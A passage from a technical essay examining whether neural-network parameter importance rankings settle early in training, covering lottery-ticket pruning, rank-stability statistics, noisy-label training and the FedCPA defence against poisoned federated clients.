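to what they call the filter distance, so changes near the top count far more. Swapping the first and second filters adds 1.04 to the distance. Swapping the 100th and 101st adds 0.0002, about 5,000 times less.

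On a wide ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the filter distance between epochs changed rapidly for about 15 epochs. The ranking had then "relatively converged", and was fully stable from around epoch 60. This is better evidence of a stable ranking than a settled mask, because a reshuffle among the largest filters would have shown up clearly. The top filters may therefore still be changing order in a network that is ready for pruning at epoch 15.

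The evidence still concerns filters rather than individual weights. A 3 × 3 filter with 512 input channels has 4,608 weights, and its overall magnitude can stay steady while the weights within it change rank. The batch-normalization factors in You and colleagues' experiments are further removed from weight rankings. Each factor is a single trainable number, and implementations usually start all of them at the same value. Their ranking therefore begins as a tie, and some of the rapid change in the first few epochs comes from breaking it.

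### Transformers and diffusion models

*Early Transformers* (Cheekati, 2024) applied the mask-distance test to four transformers, pruning the smallest weights. The masks of two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 passed at around epoch 20. Those of the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, passed at epoch 2 under a stricter threshold of 0.01.

| Model | Unpruned | 10% removed | 30% removed |
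|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 85.11% | 84.3% | 82.05% |
| Swin-T | 89.5% | 89.54% | 88.95% |
| GPT-2 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% | 86.0% | 86.02% |

RoBERTa lost almost eight points although its mask had settled, so a settled mask didn't guarantee a good subnetwork. It lost the same amount at both pruning levels, which suggests that something in the procedure other than the choice of weights caused the loss.

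The language-model results provide little evidence about how early a ranking forms. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the largest weights after two epochs are mostly those that were largest before fine-tuning. For the image classifiers, the threshold was 0.1, which allows half of the removed set to change from one epoch to the next when 10% of the weights are removed.

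Diffusion models generate images by removing noise from a random starting image in many small steps. In *Early-Bird Diffusion*, Whalen, Du and colleagues (2025) found early-bird tickets in these models after about 0.5% to 2.5% of training. They applied several scores to the same CIFAR-10 model, with structured pruning at two levels. FID measures image quality, and lower values are better.

| Score | Found at | FID, 30% removed | FID, 50% removed |
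|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, checked every epoch | epoch 4 | 5.71 | 7.32 |
| Taylor (gradient-based) | epoch 25 | 5.68 | 7.69 |
| Diff-Pruning (gradient-based) | epoch 25 or 26 | 6.10 | 8.20 |
| Magnitude, checked every step | step 877 or 1,144 | 5.33 | 7.46 |

How early the important weights settle depends on the score used to define importance. The magnitude mask settled about six times sooner than the gradient-based ones, and the subnetworks were of similar quality. If the epochs are numbered from zero, the magnitude mask passed the test at the earliest possible epoch, because a queue of five masks is first full at epoch 4.

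When the test passes depends heavily on the interval between checks. In the last row, Whalen and colleagues compared masks after every training step, and the test passed after about 0.1% of the 900,000 steps, because weights can't move far in one step and consecutive masks are therefore similar. That mask was still the best of the four at 30% pruning and second best at 50%, so waiting for the mask to settle evidently didn't help in this model.

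Whalen and colleagues then found a separate ticket for each of three noise ranges, removing 30% to 80% of the network depending on the range. Training the three tickets in parallel was 2.9 to 5.8 times faster than training the unpruned model, though some of that speedup comes from the parallel training rather than from finding the masks early.

### How much initialization decides

Magnitude masks might settle early because training quickly identifies the useful weights, or because the weights that start out largest stay largest. In the second case, the ranking would be stable but uninformative, since the initial order is random.

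In their appendix on LeNet, Frankle and Carbin compared the weights in the full network that would end up in the winning ticket with the rest. The ticket's weights moved further during training and were more likely to grow in magnitude. This counts against the idea that tickets succeed because their weights start close to their final values. Frankle and Carbin thought it offered some hope of recognizing tickets earlier in training.

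But they also pointed out that magnitude pruning would produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose two weights start at 0.3, and training happens by chance to move one up by 0.2 and the other down by 0.2. Pruning keeps the first, now at 0.5, and removes the second, now at 0.1. The surviving weights will have grown whether or not their growth was related to usefulness.

The link between a weight's initial and final size varied by layer and optimizer. With Adam, the surviving weights in LeNet's second hidden layer and output layer had mostly started out large, but in the first hidden layer the survivors had the same spread of initial values as the whole layer. With SGD, survivors in every layer tended to have started out large. Training settings therefore partly determine how much of the final ranking is already present at initialization. Liu and colleagues also found that initially large weights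 stayed large more often at a low learning rate than at a high one.

In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) used SGD to train networks with two hidden layers for up to 1,000 epochs on three datasets of small images, then plotted each weight's final value against its initial one. Most weights barely changed. Weights that started out large were more likely to receive large updates, usually in the direction of their sign, so they tended to grow in magnitude and keep that sign.

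Before training, Jesus and colleagues set some of the weights between the two hidden layers to zero so that an image of the weight matrix showed the letter "a". After 1,000 epochs of training with 512 neurons per layer, the letter was still clearly visible, and the network had trained as well as one without it. In a network with 256 neurons per layer, the letter disappeared when training broke down and the loss rose sharply. On this dataset, the letter remained visible in networks with more than about 300 neurons per layer.

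Jesus and colleagues suggest that some weights start out slightly better suited to the task by chance, and that training keeps favouring them. They compare this to youth sport, where children born early in the selection year gain a lasting advantage. This is possible, but the plots don't test it. If most weights hardly change, their ranking by magnitude is still mostly their random initial order.

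The initial ranking can't fully explain the final one in larger networks. In LeNet, subnetworks made of the initially largest weights did worse than winning tickets given new random values, so the final ranking must contain information that the initial one lacks. Grosse and Backes found that ResNet-18 masks from the same initial weights overlapped no more than random masks when the randomness of training differed, so the final ranking can have inherited little from the initial one. The persistence that Jesus and colleagues observed seems limited to wide, shallow networks whose weights move little during training.

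### When the learning rate does the settling

If the learning rate falls tenfold and the gradients stay the same size, plain SGD moves the weights a tenth as far per epoch, so the ranking changes more slowly. At a learning rate of zero, every mask distance would be zero even if training were unfinished.

The schedule in "Drawing Early-Bird Tickets" (You et al.) cuts the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 80, about when the masks stop changing. A lower rate by itself makes the masks change less, so their final stability is weak evidence that the network has found its important channels. The slowdown around epoch 10 is more convincing, because the rate was constant then. A rate cut may also explain the timing for the wide ResNet-18. A common ImageNet schedule cuts the rate tenfold at epoch 60, and if the run used it, the ranking of weights would have frozen then in any case. A fairer test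 would keep the rate constant, or compare masks after equal amounts of weight movement instead of equal numbers of epochs.

*On the Relationship Between Model Training Dynamics and Early Pruning Periods* (2024) varied the learning-rate schedule along with the dataset, model size and pruning score. It reports that networks first become easy to prune during a period before the end of training. ResNets on CIFAR reached this period early and could then be compressed by up to 90% with little loss of accuracy. But a network can become easy to prune while its mask is still changing, as long as many masks would work. The results of Paul and colleagues suggest that this is common when pruning individual weights, because a mask drawn at the rewinding point does worse than the one from the end of training, so the two must differ.

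### Language-model checkpoints

Some developers of language models publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during pretraining, which let researchers follow a ranking through a full-scale run. In *Supernodes and Halos*, Cherilyn and Safaai (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from about 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. They scored the channels of each feed-forward block. A channel is one intermediate value together with all its incoming and outgoing weights. Its score is half the average of (activation × gradient)², an estimate of how much removing the channel would raise the loss.

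In Llama-3.1-8B, masking half the channels, including the top 1%, raised perplexity from 6.2 to more than 800,000. Masking the same number of other channels did far less damage.

During OLMo's pretraining, the share of the total score held by the top 1% of channels in each layer rose from 18.6% to 71.7%. The set of top channels took longer to settle. At the earliest checkpoint, its Jaccard similarity with the final top 1% was 0.5%, the level expected by chance. At the last checkpoint before the final one, the similarity was 46.7%, so about 36% of the final set was not yet in place. Some of that late turnover may come from a second training stage, which the final model had been through but the other nine checkpoints had not. Gallego-Feliciano (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, similarly found that massive activations develop during training, so the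 weights behind them can't have had their full importance from the start.

The early-bird test would not have detected any of this, because two random masks that each keep 1% of the channels differ at only 2% of positions, far below the test's threshold of 0.1 (10%). The top 1% would have passed the test at the first check, when its overlap with the final set was no better than chance.

A coarser ranking shows the same gradual drift. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) ranks a model's blocks, its repeated layers, by how sensitive the model is to skipping each one. Across 11 combinations of model and type of text, the median Spearman correlation between rankings was:

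| Checkpoints apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.906 | 0.831 | 0.730 | 0.675 |

The correlation between the first and last checkpoints ranged from 0.380 to 0.785. The order of the blocks was always partly preserved, but comparing neighbouring checkpoints makes it look more settled than it is. Each model's ranking also covers only a few dozen blocks.

There is also evidence on finer rankings, but it concerns gradients rather than the sizes of weights. *SCAPE* (2026) tracks the 10% of entries with the largest momentum, a running average of recent gradients, in two language models with 345 million and 500 million parameters. The sets from neighbouring steps overlap strongly, partly because neighbouring averages share most of their gradients. In many layers this overlap is highest at the start of training and gradually declines.

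Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, used an early gradient mask to try to make a released model hard for outsiders to fine-tune. During the first 500 steps of training a model with 1.1 billion parameters, they selected the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. They fixed the mask once its Jaccard similarity with the previous one had stayed at 0.99 or above for five steps, then trained only the selected weights and kept the mask secret. Before fine-tuning, the released model did about as well as an ordinary one, but both scored close to chance on several tests, so the comparison can't show that the mask had found the important weights.

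The largest weights may not be the most important ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cherilyn and Safaai found almost no rank correlation between a channel's loss-based importance score and the size of its outgoing weights (−0.003) or one set of its incoming weights (−0.005), and only a weak correlation with the size of the other incoming set (0.154). A ranking of these channels by weight size could therefore settle completely without showing which channels the loss depends on. The loss-based ranking also depends on the text used to compute it. Across encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers, the top 1% sets had an average Jaccard similarity of about 6%, so changing the text can replace most of the top set even when the weights stay the same.

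## Whether the top and bottom of the ranking move least

The third premise requires the top and bottom of the ranking to move less than the middle, which settled masks don't establish. Han and colleagues tested this directly in their 2023 study of federated learning and found that ranks changed most in the middle and least at the ends. This shows that the ranking persists to some degree. But many rankings that persist at all have this pattern, so it is weak evidence that the parameters at the ends play a special role.

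### What Han and colleagues measured

The experiment used a ResNet18 with about 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, with |update × weight| as the importance score. At the start of each round, every client scores the shared model's parameters, using the change from the previous round as the update. After training on its own data, the client scores the parameters again with its own update and new weights. A parameter's rank change is the distance between its places in the two rankings.

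Suppose a shared weight is 0.50 and the last round raised it by 0.02. Its score is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010. If local training then lowers it to 0.47, its new score is 0.03 × 0.47 = 0.0141. If the old score ranks 400,000th in the shared model and the new one ranks 310,000th in the client's, the parameter's rank changes by 90,000. The score ignores signs, so a parameter can keep its rank even when training reverses direction.

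Han and colleagues averaged the rank changes over many rounds and plotted them against the starting rank. Most of the movement was among parameters of medium importance. The top parameters tended to stay where they were, and the bottom ones moved less than the middle ones. Han and colleagues suggest that the top parameters matter too much to the model's predictions to change easily, and that the bottom ones get little training because they have so little effect.

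Han and colleagues then made two copies of the shared model, training one normally and poisoning the other. They poisoned it either with wrong labels or with a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular small pattern. Both kinds of poisoning disturbed the top and bottom of the ranking more than normal training did. According to Han and colleagues, an attack may have to alter the most critical parameters to disrupt the model, and may also use previously unused parameters to store malicious information.

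The difference between poisoned and normal training persisted under changes in how unevenly the data were distributed among the clients. It also appeared on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, and on TinyImageNet. But the plots for these checks show only that difference, so the evidence that middle ranks move most in normal training comes from CIFAR-10 alone.

The comparison also covers only one round. In the paper's other experiments, 20 clients share the data and each trains for one epoch per round in batches of 64. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an average client would take about 39 steps per round and about 3,900 over 100 rounds. If the ranking experiment used the same settings, it measured persistence over roughly 1% of training.

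### What a random reshuffle would look like

Han and colleagues give no chance level for their plot, but it is easy to calculate. Let u be a parameter's relative rank, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and suppose its new rank is equally likely to be anywhere. With probability u it lands above its old place, at an average distance of u/2. With probability 1 − u it lands below, at an average distance of (1 − u)/2. The average distance moved is therefore

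(u² + (1 − u)²) / 2

If the ranking were reshuffled at random, a parameter at either end would move half the length of the list on average, and one in the middle would move a quarter. In a list of 11 million parameters, that is 5.5 million places at the ends and 2.75 million in the middle. The averages differ because a parameter at the top can fall the whole length of the list, while one in the middle can move only half that far.

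Random reshuffling would produce the largest rank changes at the top and bottom of the ranking. Han and colleagues found the opposite, so their result can't come from a ranking that is pure noise.

### Crowding in the middle

A rank change counts how many other items a parameter passes, so it depends on how close together their scores are. A runner who loses ten seconds in the middle of a marathon field may drop fifty places, while the leader may drop none. For small changes,

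rank change ≈ number of items × density of scores nearby × change in score

The score |update × weight| is a product, so random variation in either factor multiplies it. This makes a logarithmic scale natural, and taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the log scores of 11 million parameters follow a normal distribution, and one parameter's log score rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The parameter passes about 44,000 others if it starts at the median, about 15 times as many as the 2,900 or so it passes if it starts at the edge of the top 1%.

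Larger changes need a fuller calculation. The table gives the average distance a parameter moves, as a share of the whole list. It assumes that a parameter's log scores before and after a round follow bell curves, with the correlation between them shown on the left. The values for the bottom of the ranking mirror those for the top.

| Correlation between log scores | Starting at the median | Starting at the edge of the top 10% | Starting at the edge of the top 1% |
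|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random reshuffle) | 25% | 41% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 24% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

With a correlation of 0.9, parameters at the median move more than six times as far in the ranking as those at the edge of the top 1%, even though every parameter in this model follows the same rule. The top and bottom of the ranking move less because scores partly persist and become sparser towards both extremes.

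Real scores may well thin out in this way. *Neural gradients are near-lognormal* (2020) found that gradient sizes roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This support is indirect, because those gradients are with respect to the outputs of a network's layers, not its weights.

Statisticians have studied the same effect in other rankings. *Modeling the variability of rankings* (Hall and Miller, 2010) models each score as a true value plus noise and examines how far down a list the observed order is exactly right. Hall and Miller explain that extreme scores tend to be "spaced out" enough for their order to withstand noise, while middle scores lie closer together. In one example, they used 62 tissue samples to rank 2,000 genes by how strongly each was related to colon tumours. The average 90% prediction interval for a gene's rank spanned about 1,400 places, but the ranks of the top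 four genes were much more stable.

Their theory also limits what we can conclude from stability at the top and bottom of the ranking. If the true scores have thin tails, such as those of a bell curve, the number of top items ranked in exactly the right place grows roughly with the fourth root of the amount of data. Doubling that number therefore takes about 16 times as much data, and ranking more items hardly changes the number. In a ResNet18, the top 1% contains about 110,000 parameters. Many of them could stay in that set from one round to the next even if their order within it were mostly noise.

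### When weights lie close together

In *Train-by-Reconnect*, Qiu and Suda (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST. For each neuron, they ranked the incoming weights by value and recorded how far each weight moved in that ranking at every step.

Adding L2 regularization, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, made the rank changes larger and more numerous. Qiu and Suda explain that the penalty makes the weights smaller and brings them closer together, so an update swaps their ranks more easily. This fits the crowding account well, since the network, its initial weights and the optimizer were the same with and without the penalty. But they report only the average and spread of the rank changes over all the weights, so the experiment doesn't show which ranks moved most.

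In a second experiment, they tested how much of what a network learns lies in the order of its weights. They trained with an ordinary optimizer, but at regular intervals they replaced each neuron's weights with its original random values, arranged in the order produced by training. A convolutional network trained this way misclassified about 0.24% of MNIST test images, slightly fewer than with ordinary training. The original order was random and the final order held nearly everything the network had learned, so many weights must have changed rank during training. A comparison that covers one round would miss most of that movement.

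Their ranking runs from the most negative weight to the most positive, so the largest magnitudes are at both ends and the smallest are in the middle. Ranking by magnitude instead puts the small weights at the bottom, so different ranks should be stable. Suppose 11 million weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and training moves each by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

| Starting place in the magnitude ranking | Others passed |
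|---|---|
| Edge of the top 1% | about 3,200 |
| Median | about 70,000 |
| Very bottom | about 88,000 |

When weights are ranked by magnitude, the top of the ranking is still the steadiest part, but the bottom is the least steady because weights are most crowded around zero. This agrees with the finding by Paul and colleagues that retraining keeps producing new small weights. The stability of the bottom under |update × weight| may therefore not carry over to magnitude, the score used in most lottery ticket experiments.

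### Stable ends in other ranked lists

Rankings of things other than parameters also have stable ends. *Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) studied 30 ranked lists, including universities, companies, cities and English words. When items often entered and left a list, only its top was stable. When few did, the top and bottom were about equally stable. For example, Birmingham remained the most populous British local authority area in the data throughout the twentieth century, and Nairn the least.

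A network's parameters form a completely closed list, because the same 11 million stay on it throughout training. Iñiguez and colleagues explain stability in such lists with a simple model.

1. Pick an item at random and move it to a random rank.
2. Shift every item between its old and new places by one rank.
3. Repeat.

An item at relative rank x shifts when another item jumps over it from either side, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). This probability is 50% in the middle of the list and about 2% at the edge of the top or bottom 1%. Both ends are stable even though items in the model have no qualities. With an added rule that replaces random items with new ones, the model also reproduced the pattern in open lists. Morales, Flores and Gershenson (2021), in *Statistical Properties of Rankings in Sports and Games*, likewise reproduced the rank dynamics of twelve sports and games datasets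 with a random walk.

The comparison with neural networks is limited because Iñiguez and colleagues measure how often an item's rank changes at all, while Han and colleagues measure how far it moves. In a list of 11 million items, the random jumps would account for nearly all of the average distance moved, and items starting at the ends would jump furthest on average. So the model supports the general point that stable ends need no special cause, but it does not represent the federated experiment well.

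In *Beyond preferential attachment*, Somin, Altshuler and colleagues (2022) measured how much ranks changed in data on Amazon products, cryptocurrency trading and a social trading platform. They ranked the members of each network by their number of connections. A few members had a huge number of connections, and a great many had almost none.

On average, items near the top barely moved, those somewhat further down tended to fall, and those at the bottom tended to rise a long way. Somin and colleagues explain this by the gaps between neighbours. The top two items may differ by many connections, while the bottom two have about the same number. Crowding therefore predicts which parts of a ranking will be stable and which unstable, and in these networks the bottom is unstable.

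Wide gaps between items keep their ranks stable only if changes are small compared with the gaps. *Stochastic equations and cities* (2023) compares two models of population growth with the ranks of the 500 largest French cities from 1876 to 2015. In the model with mild random variation, each city's rank stays close to its average. Real cities sometimes rose or fell suddenly, and only the model with occasional very large shocks reproduced this.

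### Two scores that share a weight

Some of the persistence that Han and colleagues found comes from how they calculate their score. In both rankings, the score multiplies a parameter's update by its weight. One round of training probably changes most weights very little, as the results of Jesus and colleagues suggest, so a parameter's two scores contain different updates but nearly the same weight.

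The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. The logarithm of the score is

log |update| + log |weight|

Suppose weights and updates are normally distributed and independent, and a parameter's two updates are also independent of each other. Then log |update| and log |weight| have equal variance, whatever the scales of the weights and updates. Both scores share the same weight, which accounts for half of the variance in each log score, so the log scores have a correlation of 0.5. A ranking by |update × weight| would persist to this extent even if the updates were pure noise.

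In the bell-curve table, movement is nearly even across the ranking at a correlation of 0.5. Parameters at the median move 23% of the list, and those at the edge of the top 1% move 18%. The shared weight therefore removes the strong effect of random reshuffling but doesn't by itself make the ends much steadier.

Differences between layers could explain the rest. The ranking pools all layers, and some can have persistently larger weights and updates than others. Suppose half of the parameters are in layers where scores are typically ten times as large as in the others. The correlation between the two log scores then rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. In the bell-curve model, parameters at the median would then move by about 20% of the list on average, and those at the edge of the top 1% by about 10%. The ends would be clearly steadier than the middle, even though each parameter's updates were still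 random within its layer.

These are illustrations, not estimates for the actual ResNet18. They show that the reported pattern could appear even if training did not tend to favour the same parameters from one round to the next. Han and colleagues' explanation, that top parameters resist change and bottom ones are neglected, may still be right, but it has to explain more than the shape of the curve.

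### Why the poisoned models are better evidence

The comparison with poisoned models avoids many of these problems. Both copies start from the same weights, so they have the same layers and initial ranking. Crowding, layer differences and the shared weight affect both copies, so none of them alone can make the poisoned copy's ranking move more. The poisoned updates must differ in some way that affects the ranking.

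The size of the poisoned updates alone also can't explain the difference. If the weights stay nearly the same, multiplying every update by ten multiplies every score by about ten, so the ranking barely changes. Poisoning has to change which parameters receive relatively large updates to reorder the ranking substantially.

But poisoning could cause the extra movement at the ends without targeting the parameters there. In the bell-curve model, suppose normal training gives a correlation of 0.9 between the log scores and poisoned training lowers it to 0.5 for all parameters alike. The average move then increases by 10 percentage points at the median and by 16 at the edges of both the top 10% and the top 1%. The ends have more room for extra movement because they were so stable under normal training.

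A mild disturbance has the opposite effect. Lowering the correlation from 0.95 to 0.9 adds more than three points at the median but only one at the edge of the top 1%. We would therefore expect Han and colleagues' result from either an attack aimed at both ends of the ranking or one that heavily disturbs the whole ranking.

The wrong-label and backdoor attacks could plausibly disturb the ranking heavily, because at least half of each malicious client's training examples were poisoned in the tests, and in one setting all of them were. Training mostly on random labels will probably produce very different updates from training on correct labels. A subtler attack might leave the top and bottom of the ranking much closer to normal.

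*FL-OA* (2026) compares updates from seven honest and three malicious devices trained on CIFAR-100. Among the 500 parameters with the highest importance scores, the malicious updates had higher scores than the honest ones. The similarity between updates also distinguished the two groups when computed from critical parameters, but not when computed from all parameters. This supports the idea that the top of the ranking contains useful information. But the experiment includes only ten devices, and it compares the sizes and directions of updates, not changes in rank.

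Weak evidence suggests that unusual rank changes can also reveal problems other than poisoning. When Qiu and Suda trained their MNIST network with the Adam optimizer and no penalty, the average rank change rose sharply at around epochs 24 and 29, each time before the loss on held-out images got worse. They measured all ranks together, so it is unclear whether the top and bottom of the ranking were more informative than the middle.

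### Persistence beyond one round

In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B on a sequence of tasks, including mathematics, programming and conversation. They scored each parameter by a running average of its squared gradient, adjusted for differences between layers, and compared the top 1% throughout the run with the initial top 1%.

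| Share of training completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity to the initial set | 78.3% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 44.7% |
| Share of the initial set still present | 88% | 77% | 68% | 62% |

The final Jaccard similarity of 44.7% means that about 62% of the initial parameters were still in the set, since the two sets are the same size. Lin and colleagues misread the figure when they say that more than half of the initial parameters had been replaced; only 38% had. The top of this ranking therefore persisted far beyond chance through the whole run, though it lost more than a third of its members.

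An average of 12.3% of the mask changed in the eight layers nearest the input, compared with 41.2% in the eight nearest the output. Some of this change came from switching tasks, since the mask shifted noticeably after each switch. The parameter sets for different tasks overlapped only partly, with Jaccard similarities between 0.28 and 0.42.

Lin and colleagues also checked their score by adding small random changes to a sample of parameters and measuring how much the loss on an earlier task changed, which is close to the direct test of importance. The Spearman correlation between the score and the change in loss was 0.68 early in training, 0.71 in the middle and 0.69 late. The score stayed about equally informative while the top set changed, which suggests that at least part of the turnover was a real change in which parameters mattered.

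We can't tell from this run whether the top and bottom of the ranking move least, because Lin and colleagues tracked only the top 1% of parameters. Their method also froze parameters while they were in the protected set, which may have affected how long they stayed there. Persistence might differ in ordinary fine-tuning.

A fairly simple control would help separate the explanations for the federated result. It would shuffle each client's updates among the parameters within each layer, then recalculate the rank changes. This preserves the weights, the differences between layers and the distribution of updates within each layer, and removes only the link between a parameter and its own update. If the shuffled data gave the same curve, the stable ends would not be evidence that training treats particular parameters consistently.

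If the real ranking were more stable than the shuffled one, a simulation could test whether its top and bottom are unusually stable. The simulation would give every parameter's updates the same correlation from one round to the next, equal to the average in the real data. The stability of the top and bottom would need an explanation based on the roles of the parameters there only if they moved less than in the simulation. Repeating both tests on rankings 10, 50 and 90 rounds apart would show whether that stability lasts.

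## Using importance rankings as signals

A network trained on partly mislabelled data fits the correct labels first and memorizes the wrong ones later. Stopping training early limits this memorization, but the wrong labels also interfere with learning before that point. In *Robust Early-Learning*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) used an importance ranking to reduce this interference. Drawing on the lottery ticket hypothesis, they argue that only some parameters, which they call critical, matter for fitting correct labels, while the others tend to fit wrong ones.

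### Training on wrong labels

At each training step, the method scores every parameter by |gradient × weight|, as Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *FedES*, and divides the parameters into critical and non-critical. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes the two update rules:

- **Critical parameters** take a normal gradient step.
- **Non-critical parameters** ignore the gradient and only shrink slightly towards zero (weight decay).

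Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.4, so its score is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.54 if 0.2 is high enough to count as critical. If it isn't, the weight falls to 0.4995, assuming a decay rate of 0.01.

This may work because correctly labelled examples tend to push a parameter in the same direction, while random wrong labels push in many directions and partly cancel out. A large average gradient then mostly reflects correct labels. The argument is weaker if the mistakes are systematic, such as when one kind of cat is always labelled as a dog.

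Because the method divides the parameters again at every step, a parameter can be critical in one step and non-critical in the next. The method therefore doesn't need a stable ranking, only that some parameters matter more than others and that the score helps identify them. Zeng and colleagues point out that it also needs prior knowledge, such as the share of wrong labels.

Xia and colleagues reported better results than the leading methods of the time. A later paper that Xia co-wrote, *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024), gives a less favourable picture. It compared the method with ordinary training over five runs, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100. These are the test accuracies with 40% of the training labels wrong:

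| How the wrong labels arise | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Xia et al. | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, Xia et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other class, at random | 86.3% | 86.3% | 60.6% | 61.8% |
| Confusion of similar classes | 87.8% | 88.4% | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| Always the neighbouring class | 87.4% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 55.4% |
| Dependent on the image | 84.0% | 82.7% | 57.9% | 61.6% |

The method makes little difference on CIFAR-10 and helps by one to four points on CIFAR-100. With 20% of labels wrong, it helps by two to five points on CIFAR-100. On Food-101 and Clothing1M, two large datasets with naturally occurring label errors, it does about one point worse than ordinary training, though each figure comes from a single run.

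Even the gains on CIFAR-100 don't show that the ranking was correct, because updating fewer parameters at each step could reduce memorization regardless of which ones were updated. A control experiment that updates the same number of randomly chosen parameters would separate the two effects.

The 2024 paper also proposes a method that needs no ranking. It writes every weight as the sum of two numbers. Early in training, the first number moves freely while a penalty keeps the second near zero. Later, the penalties reverse, so the wrong labels mostly affect the second number. The final network uses only the first. This method beat that of Xia and colleagues in all 16 tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by half a point to almost five points. So separating early learning from late learning seems to be enough, without identifying critical parameters.

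The distance between a network's weights and their initial values may also reveal memorization, and it is simpler than a ranking because it requires no importance scores. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a proof that, under certain assumptions about the data, the weights stay near their initial values early in training and move far away when the network fits wrong labels.

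### Estimating how many labels are wrong

In federated learning, the server can't inspect the labels, and some clients may have many more wrong labels than others. Zeng and colleagues use importance scores to estimate each client's share of correct labels.

1. Train the shared model by ordinary federated averaging for ten rounds.
2. Score each client's parameters by multiplying the change in its last round by the weight it started from. Score the shared model's parameters in the same way, using the combined change.
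3. Measure the distance between the client's distribution of scores and the shared model's, and make it negative if the client's scores tend to be smaller.
4. Rescale the results so that the lowest client gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

The distance in step 3 is the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which scores must shift to turn one distribution into the other. If the shared model's scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the client's are 1, 2 and 6, the distance is 1. It stays at 1 if the client's scores are rearranged among the parameters. The estimate therefore depends on how many parameters have high scores, not on which ones do.

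In the next stage, a client with an estimate of 0.7 updates only the top-ranked 70% of its parameters, at 0.7 times the usual learning rate. The server then weights each client by its number of examples multiplied by its estimate. The published algorithm computes the scores only once, after the first stage, so it relies on an early ranking remaining useful for the rest of training.

The estimates were fairly accurate when the clients' label error rates averaged 0.5. Their mean squared error was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100. The clients' error rates had a standard deviation of 0.2, so guessing 0.5 for every client would have given a mean squared error of about 0.04. Two rival indicators had errors between 0.05 and 0.13, which is worse than guessing 0.5 every time.

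The rescaling suited the experiment, in which clients' labels ranged from mostly correct to mostly wrong. But if every client had 10% wrong labels, the method would still give one client an estimate of 0 and another an estimate of 1.

The complete method had the highest accuracy in 15 of 16 tests with artificial mistakes. In one of them, with unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data and 30% of labels wrong on average, the accuracies were:

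| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 58.8% |
| Discarding clients with an estimate below 0.5 | 67.9% |
| Weighting clients only | 74.3% |
| Selective updating only | 76.2% |
| Weighting and selective updating | 85.7% |

Selective updating also lowers the learning rate for clients with poor labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter choice. On Clothing1M, the complete method reached 73.0%, compared with 70.5% for ordinary averaging and 72.6% for the best competing method.

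### How FedCPA compares clients

Many defences against malicious clients in federated learning look for updates that lie far from the others, measured by Euclidean distance. But honest clients with different data also send very different updates, so an honest update can lie as far from the others as a malicious one. Han and colleagues designed FedCPA (federated learning with critical parameter analysis) for this situation, based on their finding that poisoning disturbs the top and bottom of the importance ranking more than normal training does.

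The server scores each client's parameters by |update × weight| and extracts the top 1% and the bottom 1%. The similarity between two clients is the sum of four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- the Jaccard similarity of their top sets;
- the Jaccard similarity of their bottom sets;
- the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the parameters that both top sets contain;
- the same correlation for the parameters that both bottom sets contain.

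A client's normality score is its similarity to the previous round's shared model plus its average similarity to the clients in the current round. Han and colleagues added the comparison with the shared model because most of the clients selected in a round might happen to be malicious and resemble one another.

The example below uses three clients and sets of three parameters, each listed from more to less important. Clients 1 and 2 are honest, and client 3 is malicious.

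| | Top set | Bottom set |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | A, B, C | J, K, L |
| Client 1 | A, B, C | J, K, L |
| Client 2 | A, B, D | I, K, L |
| Client 3 | B, A, E | F, L, K |

Clients 1 and 2 share two of four distinct top parameters and two of four distinct bottom parameters, so each Jaccard similarity is 0.5. They rank the shared parameters in the same order, which adds 1 for the top set and 1 for the bottom set, so their total similarity is 3. Clients 1 and 3 have the same overlaps but rank the shared parameters in the opposite order. Their correlation of −1 becomes 0 when rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, so their total similarity is 1.

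To turn normality scores into weights, the server rescales them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With s for the rescaled score,

weight = ln(s / (1 − s)) + 0.5

and the server replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A client with s below about 0.38 has no influence, and one with s above about 0.62 has full influence.

| | Similarity to shared model | Average similarity to clients, including itself | Normality | Rescaled | Weight |
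|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 4 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Client 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 5.67 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Client 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

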